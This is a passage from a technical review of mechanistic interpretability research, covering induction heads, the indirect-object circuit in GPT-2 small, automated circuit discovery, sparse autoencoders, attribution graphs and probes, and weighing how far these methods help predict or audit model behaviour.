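Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that each head performs two separable operations. One determines where it reads. The head compares the current position with each position up to that point and divides its attention among them, using a matrix usually written *W*_QK. The other determines what it writes, using a matrix *W*_OV. If *Aₜₛ* is the share of attention that position *t* gives to position *s*, the head adds

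Σ*ₛ* *Aₜₛ* *W*_OV *xₛ*

to the residual stream at *t*. Two heads could thus attend to the same word and copy different information from it. McCormick (2025) points out that ordinary code obscures this structure, because programmers join the matrices of all the heads together.

The best-known product of this analysis is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the next token should be "ley". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. When the model processes the first "Dursley", a previous-token head records at the position of "ley" that the token before it was "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the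 score of "ley" as the next token. This can work with a name the model has never seen, because the mechanism depends on repetition rather than on particular words.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, went further and argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Later experiments support a version of this claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models artificial token sequences to learn from the prompt, then silenced all the induction heads. The performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while silencing the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion weights also became much worse but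 stayed above chance, so something else in it must have contributed.

Researchers have also predicted how long an induction head takes to appear during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the weights move within only 19 dimensions, and finds that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Developers would like to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and this result allows that kind of prediction for a harmless ability in a model simplified to make the mathematics tractable.

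### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

Wang and colleagues, four of whom worked only at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to explain a complete behaviour in a model that had not been simplified for the purpose. They chose GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and had it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

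They measured the behaviour by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

To find the heads responsible, they used a form of activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted copy, in this case one with three unrelated names, and records the activations. She then reruns the original but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the component carried information the model needed. Wang and colleagues' refinement, path patching, replaces the activation only along a chosen route, such as the direct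 one from a head to the output. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. By patching the direct routes to the output, they found three name-mover heads in the tenth and eleventh layers, which attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

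Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Four heads in the eighth and ninth layers steer them away from "John". When the researchers patched the route from those heads to the name movers, attention shifted back to "John". The four heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Some of these attend directly from the second "John" to the first, and others are induction heads. The induction heads here supply a pointer to where "John" first appeared instead of predicting the word that followed it last time, so a researcher who assumed they were doing their usual job would have misread the circuit.

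The complete circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages that carried no information about the particular names, the circuit retained 87% of the original score difference. They use "faithfulness" to mean only that the circuit performs about as well as the full model. ARCHES called for explanations that match the process behind a decision, and a circuit can pass this test without matching that process. In fact, a smaller version that left out two kinds of head came even closer to the full model's score.

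Wang and colleagues knew this and devised a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model should do similar damage to each. The damage was similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole categories of heads. But when they searched for sets that would damage the two differently, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score difference. Redundancy was part of the trouble, because when they disabled all three name movers, other heads took over and the score difference fell by only 5%. They called these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit, but the gaps suggest that the circuit was still missing something.

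The circuit also covers only attention. Each layer of GPT-2 small has a second part, made of ordinary neurons, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. When they disabled these parts in every layer after the first, the model could not do the task. The 26 heads therefore achieved the 87% with the help of many neurons whose role nobody had explained.

### Automating the search

Finding such a circuit by hand takes considerable effort and intuition. Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, and his colleagues set out to automate part of the process, which they divide into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with example prompts and a way to score it. They then decide how finely to divide the model into parts. Finally, they patch the connections between the parts until they have removed as many as possible. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) performs this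 last step.

ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the value with one from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the full model. ACDC permanently removes the connection unless the substitution increases this distance by at least a threshold *τ*. For example, if *τ* is 0.01 and the distance so far is 0.100, ACDC removes a connection whose substitution raises the distance to 0.104 but keeps one whose substitution raises it to 0.130. With a lower threshold, ACDC keeps more connections.

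Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already found. One of these lets GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had identified all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in their account. On the indirect-object task, it tended to miss the heads that make the right answer less likely, because removing a harmful part does not make the score worse. Its results also depended heavily on the settings. For two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it substituted values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it substituted zeros. Researchers studying an unexplained model would not know in advance which setting will give the right answer.

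The comparison also relies on the human-made circuits being correct, but Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. The indirect-object circuit has since become a poor test for newer tools, because it is so well known that an AI system could recite it without being able to find it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts, apparently from memory, since the answer refers to published work and wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

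ACDC makes circuit research faster, but people still have to choose which behaviour to study first. This seriously limits its use for checking that a model is safe before release. Critch and Krueger were worried about capabilities that developers had failed to recognise, and a developer cannot write example prompts for a behaviour she has not thought of.

Both papers cite safety literature. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika for the view that safe deployment depends on interpretability, and Conmy and colleagues cite the same paper and a 2020 overview of safety proposals by Evan Hubinger. Neither paper cites Critch. ARCHES may have reached these researchers indirectly, but they had other sources for the safety argument. Their methods extend the circuits work and a separate line of research on language.

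### The ancestry in language research

Many newcomers learn the history that runs from *Distill* to Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe another, in which researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. These researchers' workshop, BlackBoxNLP, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. The association gave interpretability its own track in 2020. Researchers in the field had already trained probes, traced grammar through attention heads and linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax.

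They had also learned that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Some badly designed probes even seemed to extract more from random numbers than from trained representations. This problem led researchers to intervene, changing something inside the model to see whether its behaviour changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to 2020 work by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, though a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper. Wang and colleagues were more careful, describing path patching as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method.

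On this account, the circuits approach was new in computer vision, where the usual method was to highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from that. When the same people moved to language, they entered a field that already had similar goals and tools, and several of its members complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing them. Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the newcomers with real advances. Earlier researchers had described individual heads with predictable habits, for instance, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads cooperate. (Saphra is also an author of the survey by Barez and colleagues, which likewise stresses the older roots, so the two histories are not independent.)

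Activation patching, the field's most important causal tool, came from people trying to understand language models for their own reasons. That makes it harder to argue that the field needed ARCHES to acquire it.

The same history makes it more plausible that ARCHES influenced who joined the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that language models posed an existential risk that understanding them better might reduce. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in research grants. ARCHES had made one such argument about existential risk at length, but there were several others, and Saphra and Wiegreffe do not cite ARCHES even though they discuss this recruitment in some detail.

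### What a circuit lets people predict

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, it should struggle when both names are repeated. They tried passages in which John and Mary visited a shop, an extra sentence said that Mary had enjoyed her day, and John then gave some milk to a person whose name the model had to supply. The model wrongly preferred "John" to "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

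This is the clearest success at prediction among the early language circuits. Researchers used their knowledge of the internals to find a new situation in which the model failed, and the control shows that it failed for roughly the expected reason. It is less certain that the internals gave them an advantage. No second group looked for failures using the model's behaviour alone, and Wang and colleagues concede that with enough effort people could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that the heads steering attention away from "John" were attending to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis had not covered.

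Even on ordinary sentences, the circuit explains less than one might infer from the 99.3% figure, which compares only two names and ignores every other word the model might produce. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of such prompts right, presumably because an answer counted as right only if the correct name was the model's first choice among all tokens. Someone who knew the circuit thoroughly could predict which of the two names the model would rank higher, but not always whether it would produce a name at all.

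The explanation also does not transfer easily to a larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer. But some of those heads did not attend to either name, and the researchers could not yet explain what they were doing.

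## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

To read an algorithm from a network's weights, a researcher has to know what the neurons at each end of a connection detect. Many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to one recognisable thing, but neurons in language models have proved harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A strong weight from this neuron to a later one might matter for Korean, citations or both, and a researcher cannot tell which from the weight alone. Researchers could not extend the circuits programme far into language models until they could find better units than neurons.

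### More features than neurons

*Zoom In* had named a likely cause, superposition, in March 2020. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative as well as positive, and that it has to represent three features: Korean text, citations and dialogue. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

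*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Korean text on its own produces the activations (1, 0). A later neuron can test for a feature by multiplying each activation by the feature's matching coordinate and adding the products. The test gives 1 for Korean and −0.5 for both citations and dialogue. The neuron's rule turns each −0.5 into 0, so all three results are correct.

Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If a text contains both Korean and citations, the activations add up to about (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for those two features each give only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It is also easier in a real layer, which has thousands of dimensions. That leaves room for a great many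 directions that are nearly at right angles, so they interfere much less than these three do.

Someone who studies one neuron at a time cannot see any of this. In the example, the first neuron's activation rises for Korean and falls for the other two features, while the second neuron's rises for citations and falls for dialogue.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition by forcing nearly all the neurons to be inactive at any one time, but the active neurons still had several unrelated meanings. They explained this with a model that has a single on–off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average loss, the measure of prediction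 error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues decided to leave the model as it was and separate its features afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Let *x* be the list of activations in the layer under study. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature *i* is active:

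*fᵢ* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ)*ᵢ*

Here *W*ₑ is a matrix of weights, *b*_d and *b*ₑ are lists of constants, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the features' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *b*_d + Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ* *dᵢ*

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*

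The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for activity, weighted by *λ*. There are usually many more features than neurons. Each direction has a length of 1. Barez and colleagues explain that training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every *fᵢ* and lengthening every *dᵢ* to compensate.

The three directions from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the activations are (1, 0), the constants are zero and *λ* is 0.1. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the activations perfectly, but so do strengths of 2, 1 and 1, since 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ is also (1, 0). The reconstruction error is therefore zero both for strengths that indicate only Korean and for strengths that indicate a lot of Korean with some citations and dialogue. The penalty distinguishes them because it is 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

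The penalty also tends to make standard sparse autoencoders understate how active a feature is. If the Korean feature's strength is 0.95 instead of 1, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.095, so the total is 0.0975, slightly below the 0.1 for the correct strength. Barez and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

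### Mathematics from outside *Distill*

Sparse autoencoders have a longer history than the circuits programme. Barez and colleagues trace them to neuroscientists who suggested that brains represent the world with small numbers of active cells. In 1996 Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into sparse components and found that these matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Meanwhile, signal-processing engineers had been describing signals as sums of a few items from an "overcomplete" dictionary, one with more items than the signal has dimensions. Researchers later worked out how to learn good dictionaries from data.

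The older methods usually solve a separate optimisation problem for each signal, which would be too slow for billions of activations. An autoencoder's encoder computes its answer in one step. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and also preferred the autoencoder because a sufficiently powerful method might recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot use. An encoder has about the same power as one of the model's own layers, so the model can probably use whatever the encoder extracts.

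Researchers outside Anthropic also applied this mathematics to language models. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge considerable earlier work applying dictionary learning to network activations and say their autoencoder resembles one by Sharkey and colleagues. Other researchers had independently taken up the approach in response to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Cunningham and colleagues had written up results just before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

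This part of the field's history can therefore be explained largely without ARCHES. *Zoom In* posed the problem, and the main idea for solving it was more than twenty years old. Bricken and colleagues foresaw several uses for features, including monitoring a network for particular features. This resembles the internal records that Critch and Krueger wanted, but anyone who had learned to detect features would probably think of it.

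### What the dictionaries contained

*Towards Monosemanticity* is about a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which Bricken and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens. They then trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely.

One of the sparse autoencoder's features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. The neuron most similar to the Arabic feature responds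 to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone looking only at neurons would not have noticed the feature.

Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because it is easy to check. To assess more typical features, one of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from across each one's range of activity. By their own rough judgement, a score above 8 meant a feature was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer could not even guess what the neuron represented. To test whether the features merely reflected patterns in the text, they also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. They could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single tokens.

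To estimate how much the dictionary missed, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The increase in loss was 21% of the increase from switching the neurons off, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the neurons' contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These percentages measure reconstruction, and some of the features that contributed to it may not have been interpretable. Bricken and colleagues write that the question they are "least able to answer" is how much of the model their features explain.

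Bigger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while the 4,096-feature dictionary had three and the next size up had many more. One large dictionary had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Sometimes a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, so that, for example, a feature for American cities doesn't respond to New York or Los Angeles. That would be a serious flaw in an alarm based on one feature, which would miss any cases another feature had taken over.

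Templeton and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024. In well under a year, the method had moved from a one-layer test model to something like a commercial one. But a dictionary of features only lists what a model represents, and explaining an answer also requires knowing how one feature leads to another.

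### From a dictionary to a graph

A feature that goes into a layer may affect a feature that comes out through hundreds of polysemantic neurons. Unlike an autoencoder, which reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder receives the input to a layer's neurons and reproduces their output, so its features can replace the neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used similar inserted modules to make much of GPT-2 small's computation linear, which allows researchers to calculate each part's effect exactly instead of approximating it.

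Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the output of that layer and every later one. The features' activations at layer *ℓ* and the reconstructed output of its neurons are

*aˡ* = JumpReLU(*W*ₑ*ˡ* *xˡ*) and *ŷˡ* = Σ*ₖ*≤*ₗ* *W*_d*ᵏ*→*ˡ* *aᵏ*

where *l* and *k* number the layers, and JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. Many layers of a model may amplify the same concept in turn. In an example about Copenhagen, transcoders confined to one layer each produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to follow, but if the real model does pass the signal along a chain, the simplification is wrong about how the model works.

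Replacing all the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer language model. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To exclude trivial cases, they used only prompts on which the original's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80%. Reconstruction was less accurate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Even with 30 million features, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

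A replacement that gives a different answer half the time cannot be trusted to explain the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version for each prompt. They add an error term at every layer and position to correct the transcoder's mistakes, and they fix the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at their values in the original model. The local version then matches the original's output exactly, but it would do so however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

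An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the value

*A*ₛ→ₜ = *a*ₛ *w*ₛ→ₜ

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛ→ₜ is the rate at which the target's input rises as that activation increases, counting every direct route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. For instance, suppose that a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, so that the edge is 1.5. If a feature for "state" adds 0.4 and an error term subtracts 0.3, the Texas feature's total input is 1.6. With a threshold of 1, the Texas feature is active at 1.6.

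This is the 2018 attribution formula, but its assumption that effects are linear now holds. Fixing the attention patterns and bypassing the neurons makes the relation between features linear for a given prompt, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of this procedure to Dunefsky and colleagues, who worked with single-layer transcoders.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output and group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one graph about an acronym, reducing the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms, from 0.87 to 0.70.

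### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow a sentence of this kind.

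In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas features, so the model seems to use both paths.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model produced "Sacramento".

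This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. It is weaker evidence about how much that step normally contributes to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which creates activations the model would not produce by itself. The intervention method also guarantees that some effects on intermediate features will agree with the graph, so the researchers give more weight to the model's output.

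Other researchers have since found much the same circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a way to label attribution graphs automatically, reports that this model also retrieves the state before its capital. Such work became easier in May 2025, when Anthropic released software that generates attribution graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of models.

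### Prompts the graphs cannot explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The estimate is informal, since the researchers picked the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Still, it suggests that an attempt to explain a particular answer will fail more often than not.

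Many failures arise because the method takes attention patterns as given. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The attribution graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which researchers could already explain in 2021. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude to choose the year in which the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method for explaining attention patterns through features and adding these explanations to the graphs.

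Error terms cause other failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters, and Claude refused. They could not find out why, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Such a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training text, so poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But people who want to misuse a model will often write unusual prompts, and developers most need explanations of how a model handles unfamiliar input.

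The parts of a graph that consist of features are reasonably accurate at short range. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew with each further layer, and larger dictionaries did not reduce them. An explanation with many steps is therefore less reliable than one with few, even if each step looks plausible.

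These gaps matter because the aim is to know whether a model is safe before releasing it. Lindsey and colleagues say they might get lucky and catch a dangerous mechanism, but that finding none would be only very modest evidence of safety, since their method could easily have missed one. The method gives insight into a quarter of prompts, which is far less than that aim requires.

### Cheaper circuits in 2026

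The time needed to read each graph also limits coverage. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours. A developer could not spend that long on each of the millions of prompts that a commercial model may receive in a day. *ADAG* automates the sorting and labelling of features. For a set of questions about capitals, it divides the features into 64 groups and has a language model describe them.

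Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, try to reduce the cost of finding connections. The leading method they compare themselves with tests connections by estimating the effect of changing them, which takes two forward runs and one backward run of the model for every example. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model forward once per example to record its activations, then uses statistics to work out which earlier features predict which later ones. For features *Zᵢ* at one layer and *Zⱼ* at a later one, it chooses the connections *A* that minimise

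‖*Zⱼ* − *A*ᵀ*Zᵢ*‖² + *λ*‖*A*‖₁

Like a sparse autoencoder, CircuitLasso balances prediction error against a penalty that removes all but the strongest terms. On a benchmark of 16 artificial tasks with known circuits, and on the indirect-object task, it was about as accurate as competing methods and much faster. Yin and colleagues applied it to models with up to 9 billion weights.

CircuitLasso needs less computation because it doesn't use interventions, which allow researchers to distinguish causation from correlation. If a third feature activates two others, one of the two may predict the other without affecting it. Yin and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a map of which components depend on which, not the causal effect of each connection. The computation still grows with the square of the dictionary size. Two layers with 100,000 features each have ten billion possible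 connections, so very large dictionaries still require a lot of computation.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters, found by clustering the nodes of attribution graphs and searching the clusters first. On an arithmetic task, circuits of 49 to 347 nodes preserved 91% of the behaviour. This would be a large advance in scale, but there are reasons to be cautious. Uddin and colleagues gave their largest model 65,536 features for each of its 80 layers, about 5 million in all, compared with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the transcoders for each model on 100 million tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples for a model with one layer. They also leave out attention circuits, fail to reconstruct 15–20% of the variation in activations,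 and concede that they partly validate their circuits with the same kind of experiment they used to find them.

CircuitLasso uses many examples to find one circuit for a whole task, while an attribution graph covers a single prompt. A circuit for a task should be more useful for predicting what a model will do with new prompts of the same type. As with ACDC, however, somebody still has to choose the task.

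### One prompt or the next

An attribution graph explains an answer that a model has already given. Researchers trace the answer back through attention patterns and error terms specific to the prompt. To get a graph for a new prompt, they have to run the model again, which shows them the answer before they have the graph. Attribution graphs can therefore help people predict how a model will answer new prompts only if the same mechanisms recur across prompts.

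The work on poetry comes closest to a forecast. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". A person watching these features could have had a good idea of the last word before the model produced the first. However, this is only a few words' notice, which matters little to someone who can let the model finish the line, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

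Arithmetic allowed a more general test, in which Ameisen and colleagues examined features across all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one set of features in Claude determines that the last digit is 5 while another estimates the size of the total. When they suppressed features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The results still supported the account of two separate pathways.

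Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The features behind "during" in one sentence may therefore not be the ones behind it in another. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to test whether features carry over between prompts in the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2. A language model writes four or five variants of the original prompt with the same structure but different content, such as another city in place of Dallas, so that researchers can see which features keep their role.

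Even good forecasts from attribution graphs would still have to beat those of people who had seen only the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they did not register their guesses in advance or make a blinded comparison. Barez and colleagues report a more direct test of other tools by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who asked AI agents to predict how a model would have behaved in a different situation. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts. Attribution graphs might do better in such a test, but until somebody shows this, the graphs do not meet the aim of prediction even in part.

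## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Critch and Krueger imagined people using internal records to notice an undesirable pattern inside a model before a harmful act follows. This requires less of researchers than predicting the model's behaviour in a new situation. A sparse autoencoder might help, because a person could watch a feature for deceit in the same way that Bricken and colleagues watched one for Arabic. But anyone who can already name the pattern can instead use a probe, an older method that takes less compute. In early 2025 several researchers compared the two methods.

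### Reading a concept and adding one

To train a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs the model on them and records the activations *x* at one layer, often at the last token. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the model's own weights stay as they were. Suppose that the layer has two neurons, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. Activations of (2, 1) give a sum of 2 and a *p* of 0.88, while activations of (0, 1) give −2 and 0.12. An even simpler method, difference in means, skips the fitting. It averages the activations for each group of prompts and uses the difference between the two averages as *w*.

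Steering uses a direction to change what the model does:

*h* → *h* + *αw*

Here *h* is a list of activations and *α* sets the strength. If *w* is (1, 0) and *α* is 3, activations of (0.5, 2) become (3.5, 2), and the later layers process them as if the concept were strongly present.

For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has encoder weights that detect it and a decoder direction that researchers can add to the model's activations to steer it. Detecting a single feature takes one multiplication per neuron, the same as a probe, so the two methods differ mainly in how much training they need. Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder on a huge amount of text before they can use it to study any concept, whereas a probe needs only a few dozen or a few hundred labelled examples of one concept.

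### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected sparse autoencoders to help most where labelled examples are few or unreliable. An ordinary probe has thousands of inputs and may fit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each question, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B, ranging from logistic regression, the ordinary probe described above, to small neural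 networks.

The comparison simulates a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. If sparse autoencoders are useful, adding them to her options should raise her average score on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, she would choose them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and her average score would fall slightly, because the method that scores best on validation data sometimes does so by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions. They cut the training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and, in a separate comparison with logistic regression, flipped up to half the labels. On average, sparse autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

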